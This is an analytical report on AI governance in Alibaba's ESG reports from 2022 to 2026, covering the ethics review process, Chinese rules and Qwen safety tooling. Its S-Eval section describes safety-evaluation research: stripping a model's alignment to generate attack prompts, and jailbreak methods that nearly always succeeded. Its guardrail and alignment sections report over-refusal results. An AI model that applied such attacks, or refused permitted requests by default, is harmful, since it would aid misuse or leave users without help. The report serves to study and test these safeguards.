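# AI governance in Alibaba Group's annual ESG reports, 2022 to 2026

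## What Alibaba's ESG reports are and how AI entered them

Alibaba Group is a Chinese technology company founded in 1999. It runs the online marketplaces Taobao and Tmall and a large cloud computing business, and it develops Qwen, a family of AI models formerly called Tongyi Qianwen. It has published an environmental, social and governance (ESG) report every year since 2022. The later reports include a chapter on technology ethics (科技伦理), Alibaba's heading for the governance of AI and other technologies that carry ethical risks.

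An ESG report is a company's account of matters that its financial statements mostly leave out, such as its carbon emissions, treatment of staff, product safety and board oversight of management. Investors use these reports to look for risks that could cost them money later. Rating agencies use them to grade companies, and regulators, customers and campaign groups read them too. Alibaba writes with some of these readers in mind. In *2026 阿里巴巴環境、社會和治理報告* (2026), the Chinese text of its latest ESG report, the company describes a monthly ESG bulletin for investors at home and abroad and says it draws on the criteria of the main ESG ratings when it chooses topics. The company always writes the reports itself. A committee of managers, the Sustainability Steering Committee, prepares the disclosures and answers to a committee of the board.

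### What the Hong Kong rules ask for

Alibaba's shares trade in Hong Kong, where every company on the exchange's main board must publish an ESG report once a year. HKEX's *Appendix 27*, an earlier version of the exchange's rules, makes some items mandatory and the rest "comply or explain", meaning a company either reports on an item or gives considered reasons for leaving it out.

None of the items is about AI. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Guidance Note on ESG and Climate Change* (2023) lists the subjects as they stood that year. The environmental subjects were emissions, use of resources, natural resources and climate change. The social subjects were employment, health and safety, training, labour standards, supply chains, product responsibility, anti-corruption and community investment. A company could discuss a faulty AI product under product responsibility, but no item specifically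 covers how it builds or tests a model.

HKEX has since revised the rules to add new climate requirements. On January 1, 2025, the ESG Reporting Guide was renamed the ESG Reporting Code (HKEX, 2024), and companies had to start reporting against the new requirements, which are modelled on IFRS S2, an international standard for climate-related disclosures. HKEX made these requirements fully mandatory for the largest companies from January 2026. Alibaba prepared its first three ESG reports under the Guide and the last two under the Code. It also refers to several voluntary frameworks, including the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) and the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB).

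The clearest evidence of the gap comes from Alibaba's own paperwork. At the back of the 2026 report Alibaba prints an index that matches each chapter to the outside requirements it answers. The chapter on data security and privacy has two HKEX items and three SASB ones beside it. The technology ethics chapter has none from HKEX, SASB or GRI. (Cybersecurity has none either, so an empty row is no sign that the company thinks a subject trivial.)

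The exchange's rules therefore leave Alibaba's AI governance disclosures in these reports voluntary. The company chooses the topics and the level of detail, and it may change both from year to year. If it dropped the technology ethics chapter, the rules would not require an explanation. A subject can therefore appear in or disappear from the reports for editorial reasons as easily as for policy reasons.

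### The five reports

Alibaba's *Environmental, Social, and Governance Report* (2022) was the company's first full ESG report, and its opening letter is dated August 2022. The second came out on July 24, 2023, according to Huanqiu's *阿里巴巴发布2023年ESG报告* (2023), a Chinese news report. Alibaba (2024) announced the third on July 22, 2024. Alibaba filed the fourth with the exchange on June 26, 2025, and the chief executive's letter in the fifth is dated June 2026. Each report covers the fiscal year that ended on the preceding March 31.

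| Report | Published | Period covered | Length | Where technology ethics sits | Pages of that chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | August 2022 | April 2021 to March 2022 | 218 pages | "Building social trust", with privacy and data security | 193–198 |
| 2023 | July 24, 2023 | April 2022 to March 2023 | 239 pages | "Building social trust" | 199–207 |
| 2024 | July 22, 2024 | April 2023 to March 2024 | 198 pages | "Building social trust" | 157–168 |
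| 2025 | June 26, 2025 | April 2024 to March 2025 | 131 pages | A chapter of its own, "Enhancing technology ethics" | 109–110 |
| 2026 | June 2026 | April 2025 to March 2026 | 145 pages | A chapter of its own | 119–122 |

The move from August to June is related to Hong Kong's rules. They call for the ESG report to be published at the same time as the annual report, within four months of the financial year's end, as the corporate-services firm Vistra explains in *Interpreting HKEX's ESG reporting disclosure requirements*. Alibaba first released the two together in 2025. In that year's letter, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, attributed the fuller ESG disclosures to the company's dual-primary listing, which binds it to Hong Kong's rules as a home market.

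The scope of the reports has also changed. The first two mainly cover businesses that the group directly operates and controls. Alibaba widened the 2024 report to all its subsidiaries and affiliated companies, and the 2026 report covers every entity in the consolidated accounts. So "all businesses" in 2026 means a slightly different set of companies than it would have in 2022.

### How much room AI governance gets

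In 2022 Alibaba arranged its ESG work as a flower with seven petals. One petal was "Building Trust", and half of it, "Building social trust", combined ethical technology with user privacy and data security. The company kept this arrangement for three years, then replaced it in 2025 with governance, environmental and social parts. Technology ethics became the last of five chapters under business integrity, after business ethics, suppliers, data protection and cybersecurity.

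The section covering AI governance went from twelve pages in 2024 to two in 2025, probably because privacy and security, which the twelve pages had also covered, now had their own chapters. A fairer comparison counts ethics, privacy and security together. They take up 6 pages in 2022, 9 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 8 in 2025 and 10 in 2026. As the reports got shorter, the share of pages on these topics rose from just under 3% to about 7%, with most of the rise by 2024.

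The last two reports allow the cleanest comparison for technology ethics alone. The chapter doubled from two pages to four, while the whole report grew by about a tenth. The four pages in 2026 are almost entirely about AI. They cover how the company trains and runs its models, how it reviews projects for ethical risk, which safety tools it has built, and which outside standards it has helped to write. The chapter is still a small part of the 145-page report. Climate change and carbon neutrality, where the exchange does have detailed rules, fill pages 27 to 45.

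AI also appears elsewhere in the reports as a product. A separate chapter, "Developing responsible technologies", was in the part on small businesses in 2024 and moved to the part on enterprise customers in 2025. In the 2026 report, Alibaba's highlights for enterprise customers include its open-source record, with more than 400 Qwen models released to the public and about 170,000 models from many developers on its ModelScope platform. Qwen's safety certification appears with the highlights on integrity. Since 2025, Alibaba has also published an annual *AI for Good Action Report*, which it lists beside the ESG reports on its *Ratings & Awards* page.

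### 2023: the first model and the first rules

Alibaba launched its Tongyi Qianwen model on April 11, 2023, eleven days after the end of the fiscal year covered by its 2023 ESG report.

China's rules for such products followed within months. On July 13, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies published the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to research that a company keeps in-house. A provider must train its models on data from lawful sources and get consent where the data is personal. It must also label generated images and video, handle users' complaints, and act when its model produces illegal content. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people also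 need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of the algorithms with the regulator.

Alibaba's 2023 *Environmental, Social, and Governance Report* came out eleven days after the agencies published the Measures and three weeks before they took effect. Its executive summary names technology ethics as one of the core issues the company was building into its business. But the 2024 report is the first to cover a year in which Alibaba offered a large language model and had to follow a law in doing so.

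That year, Alibaba also set up a Technology Ethics Working Group under its Sustainability Steering Committee. Alibaba presents the working group as part of a general upgrade of its ESG governance, which also created working groups on supply chains and on diversity. There is therefore little evidence that it was a response to the new model or to the Measures.

### The chief executives' letters

Each report opens with a letter from the chief executive, and the five letters show roughly when the company's leaders began wanting to discuss AI in their ESG reports. Daniel Zhang, then chairman and chief executive, signed the first two. He did not mention AI in his August 2022 letter, though his list of the seven petals included one phrase about building social trust "with ethical technology".

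The July 2023 letter mentions AI only in the name of a partner, the UNESCO Chair on Artificial Intelligence in Education. This is more surprising, because Tongyi Qianwen was already three months old. Alibaba evidently considered AI a subject for shareholders that year but not yet for the ESG report. Zhang's letter to shareholders in the annual report (Alibaba, 2023) opens with a paragraph that describes new and disruptive AI technology as a force changing how people see the world.

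Wu took over the letters in 2024. He named "AI-driven" as one of the company's two core strategies and described an AI model for detecting early pancreatic cancer. He presented the challenge from generative AI as environmental, writing that the technology had raised demand for clean computing and that Alibaba therefore had to embrace green energy. He also asked staff to consider how their decisions affect society, but did not apply the point to AI.

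Safety first appeared a year later, in the June 2025 letter, which Alibaba filed with the exchange as part of its report. Wu wrote that the company upholds "rigorous standards in technological ethics and safety", at the end of a sentence that also promotes open-source technology and AI for scientific research. In the next paragraph, on scale, he wrote that developers had built over 100,000 derivative models from Qwen and shared them on the platform Hugging Face.

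By June 2026 AI was in the title of Wu's letter, "Responsible AI, sustainable development" (負責任的 AI，可持續的發展). Wu compared AI to water and electricity. He wrote that Alibaba wants AI to develop safely and reliably and to serve people, and that, overall, AI's positive effects on environmental, social and governance matters are greater than its challenges. The English version on Alibaba's *Ratings & Awards* page is slightly stronger. The company writes there that the benefits "substantially" outweigh the challenges, while the Chinese sentence has no such adverb.

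Wu's main reason for this verdict is that AI lets a company measure and trace the energy behind each computation, the reach of each service and the flow of each resource more precisely than before. He adds that wide access to AI could narrow gaps in education and spread medical resources more fairly. These are reasons to expect benefits, but they do little to establish how large the challenges are, and the only challenge he discusses at any length is the supply of clean energy. Measuring a data centre's energy use more precisely does not affect whether a model gives dangerous advice or whether someone misuses a model after downloading it. Alibaba discusses such risks in the technology ethics chapter, more than a hundred pages later.

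### Technology ethics among the "material" issues

All five reports have an appendix on materiality, the process by which a company decides which ESG topics matter enough to report. Alibaba says that in the 2026 round it listed topics from reporting standards, ratings and comparisons with its industry, then gathered views through surveys, seminars and interviews. It scored each topic and plotted it on a chart by its importance to Alibaba and its importance to society, the economy and the environment.

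The list had 22 issues in 2022 and 21 in 2026. The 2026 list has technology ethics (12) as a separate issue from technological innovation (11) and privacy and data security (17), and AI has no entry of its own. The numbers label points on the chart and are ordered by subject, not by rank. The first five issues, for example, are all environmental. Alibaba doesn't publish the scores behind the chart or the number of people it asked, so it is hard to tell how reliable any topic's position is.

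Technology ethics is on the list of material issues, but unlike other issues on the list, it has no entry in the 2026 report's table of key figures. The six-page table goes back as far as fiscal 2022 and includes diesel use, packaging, staff turnover and workplace injuries.

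## The ethics committee and how AI projects are reviewed

Alibaba's group-level Committee on Governance of Ethics in Science and Technology (the ethics committee) writes the group's internal rules on AI ethics, decides how ethics reviews should work and provides technical tools. Individual businesses, such as the cloud division, review their own projects under those rules.

### The founding of the committee

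Alibaba launched the committee on a Friday in 2022. The best account of the launch is *Alibaba’s CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an undated interview on Alizila, the company's own news site, with Cheng Li, the committee's first chair and then Alibaba's chief technology officer (CTO). Alibaba places the founding in fiscal 2023, which began on April 1, 2022. *Alibaba Appoints Its Youngest-Ever CTO in Major Executive Shake-up* (Dou, 2022) reports that Wu Zeming replaced Cheng as CTO on December 29 of that year. The launch therefore fell between April and late December 2022, after the period covered by the first ESG report and before Alibaba released its first Qwen model.

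Cheng's answers reflect that timing. When asked what worries people most about AI, Cheng began with shopping recommendations. An algorithm that ranks products by clicks and sales will favour sellers who are already popular, so small merchants lose out. The conversation also covered privacy, deepfakes and the difficulty of explaining what a model does, but not chatbots. Alibaba set up the committee with the problems of an online marketplace in mind and later applied it to large language models.

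Cheng wanted the committee to be "a gatekeeper for tech innovation". Its members were to come from DAMO Academy (Alibaba's research division), the legal and compliance teams and other parts of the company. Seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy, whom Alizila does not name, would join them. In the 2025 report, Alibaba calls the outside experts an "external advisory team" that gives the committee strategic guidance and helps with decisions. Advisers usually have less power than members, so the experts could have lost influence, but Alibaba may only have changed how it describes them.

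The committee also does research and training. Its head researcher in September 2025 was Fu Hongyu, who also directed the AI Governance Center at Alibaba's in-house research institute, according to a speaker's biography from the University of Hong Kong (2025). In fiscal 2025 the committee launched a computer ethics course that teaches employees in technical and risk management jobs to spot ethical risks during development.

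### The six principles

The committee proposed six principles at its launch, and Alibaba has kept them since. In the order of the 2025 report, they amount to:

- putting people first
- being inclusive and acting with integrity
- protecting privacy
- making technology safe and reliable
- keeping it trustworthy and under control
- governing it openly and together with others

The English wording of the fifth principle has changed. Alizila gave it as "being trustable and accountable", while the English of the 2025 report refers to controllability instead of accountability. Accountability usually means someone answers for what a system does, while controllability means people can steer or stop it. The Chinese phrase in the 2026 report, 可信可控, matches the later English, so the change may be a matter of translation.

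Alibaba lists the principles in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports without defining them, and they can conflict. Openness, for example, is a reason to publish a model's weights (its learned parameters) so that anyone can download and run it, while safety can be a reason to withhold them. The principles don't settle such a case, so the decision depends largely on who applies them and how.

### Who reports to whom

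According to the 2024 and 2025 reports, Alibaba's CTO chairs the ethics committee and heads the Technology Ethics Working Group. The working group reports to the Sustainability Steering Committee, which answers to the board's Sustainability Committee.

Having the CTO hold both posts gives the ethics rules some authority with engineers. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the CTO is responsible for getting new technology built and so has a stake in projects passing review.

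In its 2026 report, Alibaba writes that data security, privacy, cybersecurity and anti-corruption report directly to the board's Compliance and Risk Committee, while technology ethics and supplier ESG management go to the Steering Committee, under the guidance of the Sustainability Committee. Independent directors, who have no management role in the company, hold 75% of the seats on the Compliance and Risk Committee and 33% on the Sustainability Committee. This division of oversight already existed in fiscal 2025, when the compliance committee oversaw data security and cybersecurity and received quarterly briefings on data security and privacy.

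In practice, warnings about data security go straight to a group of mostly independent directors, while warnings about the ethics of an AI model go first to a committee of managers and reach directors through it.

The two board committees also have different powers. The Compliance and Risk Committee assesses the managers in charge of compliance and risk. It then advises the board's compensation committee, so that the pay of subsidiary chief executives reflects how well they manage those risks. The Sustainability Committee identifies ESG risks, evaluates programmes and advises the board on new laws and policies, but it has no comparable role in pay.

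The board still has some control over technology ethics. An independent director chairs each of the two committees, and Alibaba writes that both have control and decision-making power over the topics in the integrity chapter. Alibaba describes its inspections of AI security under cybersecurity, so a weakness that lets attackers into an AI system would probably be reported directly to the Compliance and Risk Committee. Concerns about a model that treats some groups of users unfairly would more likely go through the managers.

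### How a project goes through review

Alibaba gives its fullest account of the procedure in the 2026 report. The ethics review covers AI work that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Together with details from the 2025 report, the steps are roughly these:

1. **Identifying the risks.** The business responsible for the project works out which ethical risks it could create.
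2. **Grading them.** The business assesses how serious the risks are and chooses a procedure to match the type of technology and the level of risk. Alibaba explained in 2025 that grading helps it balance the development of AI with its governance.
3. **Reviewing the project.** In the 2025 report, reviewers use a checklist that includes compliance, informed consent, transparency and fairness.
4. **Following up.** Reviewers keep watching for changes in the ethical risks while the work continues.

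A reviewer applying the 2025 checklist to a customer-service chatbot would presumably ask whether the chatbot breaks any law, whether customers have agreed to the use of their data, whether they can tell that they are talking to a machine, and whether it serves some of them worse than others. Alibaba does not publish the checklist, the risk grades or the thresholds between them, so outsiders cannot tell which projects get a thorough review and which get a light one. The 2026 report does not mention the checklist, though reviewers may still be using it.

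The review procedure has widened since 2024. That year, Alibaba described a check before the launch of any application built on its large model. A safety team looked at the model's purpose, technology and data, and at the methods for intervening in its answers. If the team found a problem, it suggested changes and made sure developers carried them out. By 2026, the review continued after a project started and covered more than applications.

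The most important addition is the review of open-source releases. In 2026 Alibaba writes that it reviews the model weights, datasets and code it publishes, because open-source projects spread widely and are hard to trace after release. This reasoning is sound. Alibaba can change the model behind a chatbot it runs itself, or block harmful answers, but it can't do the same for copies on other people's computers. The review before release is therefore its last chance to prevent a problem, which matters a great deal because Alibaba publishes so many open models.

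In its three reports from 2024 to 2026, Alibaba does not explain who can stop a project that fails the ethics review. In the 2026 chapter on cybersecurity, it writes that security experts can veto the design of a new cloud product, but it describes no such veto for the ethics review. The ethics reviewers may well have one. Without it, a review could end in advice that a business is free to ignore.

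### What Chinese law requires

Chinese rules give Alibaba less choice about holding ethics reviews than about describing them in an ESG report. The government set out its general approach to technology ethics in 2022, the year Alibaba founded its committee, and issued the Measures for the Ethical Review of Science and Technology in 2023. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains that these rules and later ones on generative AI give institutions the main responsibility for reviewing their own work. Alibaba's arrangement, with a central committee and reviews inside each business, fits that model.

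Rules specifically for AI came on March 20, 2026, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government bodies adopted trial measures on AI ethics review, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. The ministry announced them on April 3, three days after the end of the fiscal year that Alibaba's 2026 report covers. Alibaba published the report in June but does not mention the measures in its technology ethics chapter.

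The measures concern universities, research institutions and companies that develop AI. Under the earlier draft, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, these organisations would have to set up an ethics review committee or outsource the work. The final version keeps both options. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that reviews should focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether the technology is controllable and trustworthy. Reviews must also cover details such as the criteria for selecting training data. An unofficial English text from GMT8 Press adds that reviewers should ask whether the work has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable.

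For three kinds of AI development, a company's own review isn't enough. China Electronics News lists them:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

In these cases, the company's committee or an outside service centre makes a first assessment. The company then applies for a second check by outside experts. Local authorities organise the panel for most companies, while central state-owned enterprises apply to the government department responsible for them. The panel examines whether the first assessment is lawful and reasonable and has 30 days to reply. The committee or service centre then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. It must generally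 look at the project again at least every six months, and a major change in the risks requires a new review and a new application to the experts.

A widely used Qwen chatbot could plausibly fall under the public-opinion category. But activities that already have regulatory approval in the relevant area can skip the second check, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). If officials accept the security assessment and filing under the 2023 generative AI rules as approval, Alibaba may not need the expert check for its chatbot. It is less clear whether the exemption would apply to publishing weights for others to download, which is a different activity.

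Alibaba's description is close to the measures on the general design but much vaguer on the parts that would limit the company's discretion. Alibaba mentions no second check by outside experts and gives no interval for repeat reviews. This is partly because the reporting year ended before the ministry published the measures. Practice is also still developing, and in May 2026 the ministry started a pilot programme for ethics reviews in selected provincial-level regions, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The 2027 ESG report will be the first to cover a full year under the new measures.

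### Changes from 2024 to 2026

The table sets out what Alibaba discloses in each of the last three reports.

| | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-level policies | Two: a governance code and ethics review standards | The same two | Three, with new rules on AI technology security |
| Businesses with their own ethics body | Alibaba Cloud and DAMO Academy, as examples | Taobao and Tmall, Cloud Intelligence, International Digital Commerce, DingTalk and Quark, as examples | All |
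| AI security inspections | None reported | None reported | Completed for the main businesses |
| ISO 42001 certification | Not among the certificates listed | Alibaba Cloud and DingTalk | Alibaba Cloud and DingTalk |
| Chair of the ethics committee | CTO | CTO | Not mentioned |
| Outside advisers to the committee | Not mentioned | Advisory team | Not mentioned |
| International frameworks cited | None | Global Digital Compact, Global AI Governance Initiative, EU AI Act | Global Digital Compact, Global AI Governance Initiative |
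| AI Safety Commitments | Not mentioned | Signed in fiscal 2025 | Not mentioned |

The spread of ethics bodies across the group looks like real progress, though the step from five businesses to all of them may be smaller than it seems. Alibaba introduced the earlier names with "such as", so they were only examples, and DAMO Academy, named in 2024, is missing from the 2025 list. The change in wording is better evidence of progress. In 2024 Alibaba wrote that each business "can" set up a body for ethics reviews, in 2025 that each business sets one up, and in 2026 that all of them had done so. Central rules with local reviewers suit the company's structure. In March 2023 Alibaba reorganised itself into separate business groups and companies so that each could make decisions more flexibly (Alibaba, 2023). However, standards may differ, since every business writes its own detailed rules.

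The inspections complement the ethics review, which looks at a single project, by checking whether a whole business follows the rules. In fiscal 2026, inspectors used the newly issued rules on AI security to assess AI risks in offices and in live systems. Alibaba writes that it pushed for improvements afterwards but does not describe what the inspectors found.

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate means an auditor has checked the organisation's procedures, but it doesn't show that any particular model is safe. Alibaba reported no new certificate holders in 2026.

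### What the 2026 chapter leaves out

The 2026 chapter omits four details that were in the 2025 chapter, including who chairs the ethics committee and any reference to outside advisers, though it still mentions the committee itself. The structure is probably still in place, because the technology ethics working group appears elsewhere in the 2026 report and on the company's web page *Responsible tech for a sustainable future*. But the 2026 chapter is less helpful for finding out who is responsible for AI ethics at Alibaba.

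In 2026 Alibaba also stopped naming the EU's AI Act as an inspiration for its principles. The 2025 report listed the Act with the Global Digital Compact (a United Nations agreement) and the Global AI Governance Initiative (a Chinese government proposal). The 2026 report lists only the latter two, followed by the Chinese equivalent of "and others". The omission does not change any duties Alibaba has under the Act.

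The omission of the AI Safety Commitments matters more, because they call for continuing work and Alibaba does not report in the 2026 chapter how it has carried them out. China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) published these voluntary promises, which cover areas including safety teams, model safety tests, data protection and infrastructure security. Alibaba has no need to announce its signature every year, and the signature was never a promise to an independent watchdog, since Alibaba was one of the alliance's 29 council vice-chairs when New America's *Translation* listed them.

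## Safety measures for Qwen models and services

Alibaba's 2023 report contains little on generative AI safety because the fiscal year it covers ended before the company launched its first Qwen model. The 2024 report describes the pre-launch check on applications. The 2025 and 2026 reports cover much more, from the choice of training data to the labels on generated images.

### From four phases to a longer chain

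In 2025 Alibaba divided its measures into four phases: model training, content generation, content distribution and service launch. The launch phase consisted of the ethics review. In 2026 Alibaba split training into five steps and added four kinds of measures for models and applications after release.

| Stage | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Source selection | Accepts only credible sources | Prefers authoritative texts with clear ownership and lawful origins |
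| Data cleaning | Removes risky data | Combines automatic cleaning with human review and corrects discriminatory wording |
| Labelling of training data | Not described | Separates labels for usefulness from labels for safety, with several rounds of cross-checking |
| Safety alignment | Extra pre-training, reinforcement learning and safety datasets | Safety training at every stage |
| Safety evaluation | Described separately, as a research capability | A regular step, with test questions that change as new threats appear |
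| Filtering | Reviews questions and answers | Screens questions and answers in all media |
| User notices | Not described | States the AI's limits in service agreements and takes complaints |
| Monitoring | Not described | Raises alerts about anomalies and archives records of updates |
| Content labels | Visible | Visible and hidden |

Labelling safety separately from usefulness is a sensible addition, because an answer can be accurate and useful while also helping someone commit fraud. An annotator who judges both together may reward such an answer. Developers then use the safety labels in safety alignment, where they train a model to recognise risky requests and prefer safe answers.

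Alibaba describes these procedures without giving results. It does not disclose how much data it rejects, how many unsafe answers it tolerates before a release, or what happens to a model that does badly.

Alibaba describes its adversarial testing, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, but does not report how many attacks succeeded. In fiscal 2025 it opened a practice platform for such attacks and invited outside challengers through a programme with Zhejiang, Tsinghua and Fudan universities. A year later its first global AI security challenge drew more than 3,000 participants, who ran tens of thousands of tests on models, applications and guardrail products.

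### One risky request, step by step

Suppose a tenant asks a Qwen chatbot how to get into a landlord's email account, hoping to prove that the landlord is wrongly keeping a deposit. Alibaba gives no example of this kind, but under the 2026 system the request would go roughly as follows:

1. A safety engine screens the question. It may block the request at once or let it through.
2. If the question gets through, the model's safety training should lead it to recognise a request for unauthorised access and withhold instructions.
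3. The model either refuses or explains lawful ways to recover a deposit. Alibaba favours guidance for low-risk questions, but it does not publish where low risk ends, so either response is possible.
4. The engine screens the answer. If the model has given break-in instructions after all, this is the last chance to stop them.
5. The tenant reads the answer in an interface that carries an AI label, and can complain about it.
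6. Monitoring may pick up a failure, which could then become a test question for the next model.

If the tenant had downloaded a Qwen model and run it at home, only steps 2 and 3 would remain.

### S-Eval: testing a model before release

S-Eval is an automated safety test that Alibaba developed with Zhejiang University. It uses one language model to write risky questions and another to grade the answers (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, *S-Eval*, 2024). The team built both from an early Qwen model, Qwen-14B-Chat. To make the question writer, they had to undo that model's safety alignment, because well-aligned models often refuse to write harmful prompts. They trained the grader on 100,000 pairs of questions and answers, which GPT-4 labelled and human specialists corrected.

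The questions cover eight dimensions of risk: crime, hate speech, physical and mental health, ethics, data privacy, cybersecurity, extremism and inappropriate advice. These divide into 102 narrower risks, and Alibaba repeats both figures in its 2026 report. The full set has 20,000 direct questions in Chinese and English, plus 200,000 versions that use ten known attack methods.

Yuan and colleagues tested 21 models on a sample of these questions. The safety score is the percentage of direct questions that a model answers safely.

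| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 73.1 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57.7 | 60.0 |
| ErnieBot-4.0 | 79.7 | 87.6 |

Qwen had the highest Chinese score of any open model here, but it did much worse under attack. At least one of the ten attack methods got an unsafe answer out of Qwen-72B-Chat for 99.8% of the Chinese questions, close to the average of 98.6% across the models.

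The scores are better for comparing models than for estimating the danger to ordinary users. The team removed questions that models answered safely too often, which lowers every score. A model could also score 100% by refusing everything.

The grader seems fairly accurate. Its balanced accuracy against human labels was 92.2% in Chinese and 88.2% in English, compared with 78.0% and 72.4% for GPT-4-Turbo. All the answers in that check came from a single Qwen model, so the grader may be less accurate on answers from other models. However, its English scores for 12 models correlated closely with those from Meta's LLaMA-Guard-2.

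All these models are now old. Alibaba's 2026 report gives no S-Eval scores for current Qwen models, although it calls S-Eval a recommended test set on the evaluation platform OpenCompass. Yuan and colleagues write that an unnamed "industrial partner" uses the framework on models that serve millions of people. The partner is probably Alibaba, since five of the paper's twelve authors worked there.

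### Guardrail models: checking questions and answers

A guardrail model is a separate model that checks what users type and what the main model answers. Alibaba has released two families of guardrail models, both built on Qwen3.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's AI safety researchers, describes a guardrail that reads a question, an answer or both. The first token (a word or piece of a word) it produces stands for a risk category, such as drug crimes or personal privacy, and that token's probability serves as a confidence score. An operator sets a threshold for each category, and text whose score reaches the threshold counts as unsafe. If a reviewer wants to know why, the guardrail then generates an explanation.

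Alibaba presents these explanations as a way to trace and audit decisions. They should help reviewers catch obvious mistakes. But the guardrail generates the explanation after choosing the category, so it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

The categories in Alibaba's ESG report come from S-Eval. The report lists eight dimensions and 102 categories, while S-Eval lists nine dimensions, including one for risks to minors, and 28 categories. The report therefore seems to use the older version of the scheme.

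The researchers compared guardrails by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a guardrail misses harmful text or flags harmless text. The larger version of YuFeng-XGuard, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 82.8 on ten sets of questions and 85.7 on seven sets of answers, both the highest in the comparison. These results support Alibaba's claim of leading performance on several public benchmarks.

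However, one of those benchmarks is S-Eval, whose dataset the researchers also used as a foundation for training the guardrail. Without S-Eval, YuFeng-XGuard still leads on questions, but its average on answers falls to 84.9, behind the 85.9 of Qwen3Guard-8B in its more lenient mode. YuFeng-XGuard's training data covers 25 languages, but Qwen3Guard's strict mode did slightly better on multilingual questions.

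Operators can change YuFeng-XGuard's rules without retraining it by writing new ones into its instructions. This worked well when the researchers added rules for an online shop (an F1 of 91), but less well when they widened or narrowed an existing category (an F1 of 75). About a third of the items it flagged in the second test were flagged by mistake.

The second family is Qwen3Guard, which the Qwen team introduced in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). It covers 119 languages and dialects and classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial, meaning that some operators would allow it and others would not. The guardrail treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

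For the 8-billion-parameter version, the team reports average F1 scores of 90.0 on English questions and 83.9 on English answers. These averages use the better mode for each benchmark. A company running a service would have to choose one mode without knowing which will work better, so the figures slightly overstate the performance it could expect.

The categories also reflect a view of what counts as unsafe. The team defines one category, "politically sensitive topics", as deliberately spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. On the team's own Chinese test of political questions, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.6 in strict mode, while the best rival scored 48.3. The rivals may use different rules, so the gap is weak evidence that they are worse at detecting harm.

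Outside researchers have taken up the model. *SalamahBench* (2026), for example, uses the 8-billion-parameter version in a safety evaluation of Arabic language models.

A second version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the main model generates it, so a service can stop a harmful answer partway through. According to *FreoStream* (2026), guardrails of this type often block sensitive but harmless text and become less reliable under attack.

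Alibaba also describes a "native guardrail", which reads the main model's internal activity and stops harmful text before the user sees it. Alibaba says two other tools, PlugGuard and QwenGuard, reduce mistaken refusals without retraining the main model. It gives no figures for these three tools in the ESG report and does not explain whether QwenGuard is the same as Qwen3Guard.

### Guiding the user instead of refusing

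Alibaba has proposed "constructive safety alignment", in which a model guides users on low-risk questions instead of refusing to answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about extreme dieting, for example, may be in danger without intending to harm anyone else, and a flat refusal leaves that person without help.

*Oyster-I* (2025) sets out the method. According to the paper, most safety work assumes that risk comes from malicious users, but some comes from people who ask for help in good faith. The method uses game theory to anticipate how the exchange might develop, looks for the boundary between safe and risky answers, and steers the model's reasoning towards a safe outcome. Finding that boundary is probably the hard part, since the same question can come from a worried parent or from someone planning harm.

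A guardrail may still block a helpful answer on a sensitive subject. *YuFeng-XGuard* tests for this with S-Eval 2.0, which includes constructive answers that a guardrail should allow. The paper's model scored 80.8 on answers, while Qwen3Guard-8B scored 66.3 in strict mode and 38.1 in loose mode. A service that trained its model to give constructive answers could therefore lose some of the benefit if it chose a guardrail that blocks them.

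The Qwen team's own experiment suggests that safety doesn't have to mean constant refusal. The team used Qwen3Guard to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, and graded the results with WildGuard, a guardrail from outside Alibaba. These are the figures for the model answering without extended reasoning:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Rewarded for safety only | 100.0% | 96.6% |
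| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness, penalised for refusals | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The third version was much safer than the original and refused less often, but it was somewhat less capable. With extended reasoning on, its score on a difficult science test fell from 55.9 to 51.2.

### The ethics dataset

Alibaba began building a technology ethics dataset in fiscal 2025 from purchased data, expert consultations and historical records. It organised the material under 11 labels, including the protection of minors, intellectual property and the elimination of discrimination. By 2026 the dataset had 11 dimensions and 36 narrower labels, along with a benchmark for testing models. Alibaba says it is gradually adding the dataset to model training.

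The new labels make the dataset more detailed, but Alibaba does not publish its size, so whether it has also grown is unclear. The material is in Chinese, and Alibaba does not discuss how well a model trained on it would handle ethical questions in other languages. This matters because Qwen has users around the world.

Alongside the dataset, Alibaba has published a guide to how AI models and applications should behave. It sets limits on a model's conduct and includes a procedure for resolving conflicting instructions.

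### Labels on AI-generated content

Alibaba uses visible labels, such as "AI-synthesised", so that people can recognise AI-generated content, and hidden labels in file metadata so that the company or others can trace where the content came from. Its terms forbid users to remove or maliciously alter the labels. The 2023 rules on generative AI already required labels on images and video.

Metadata is easy to lose, for example when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark in the image itself is harder to remove, and Alibaba reports that its watermark survives cropping, compression and format changes. But it describes the watermark as a research capability and does not name the products that use it. Alibaba held 43 patents on labelling technology by March 2026.

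### The national safety certificate

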